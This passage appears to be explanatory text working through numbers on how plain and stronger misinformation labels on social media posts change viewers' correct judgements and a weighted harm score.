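A judgement is correct when the viewer believes an accurate post or rejects a fake. With the plain label, the viewer rejects 16 fakes and believes 48 accurate posts, for a total of 64 correct judgements. With the stronger label, the viewer rejects two more fakes but believes three fewer accurate posts, so the total falls to 63. The stronger label halves the number of labelled posts the viewer believes, and more of those posts were accurate than fake. If the platform had labelled only fakes, the stronger label would have been a clear improvement.

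General suspicion produces the lowest belief in fakes but also the fewest correct judgements, because most unlabelled posts in this feed are accurate. Researchers who showed people only fakes would rank it the best of the four columns. Implied authenticity improves accuracy here for the same reason, but it would reduce accuracy if most unlabelled posts were fake. It would also reduce accuracy, to a total of 62 correct judgements, if it raised belief only in false posts, the pattern in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

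Counting correct judgements treats every mistake as equally serious, but a platform may reasonably consider some mistakes worse than others. With the plain label, the viewer believes 14 fakes and doubts 22 accurate posts. With the stronger label, and no change in belief in unlabelled posts, the viewer believes 12 fakes and doubts 25 accurate posts. If believing a fake does twice as much harm as doubting an accurate post, the harm score is 50 for the plain label (2 × 14 + 22) and 49 for the stronger one (2 × 12 + 25), so the stronger label becomes slightly better.
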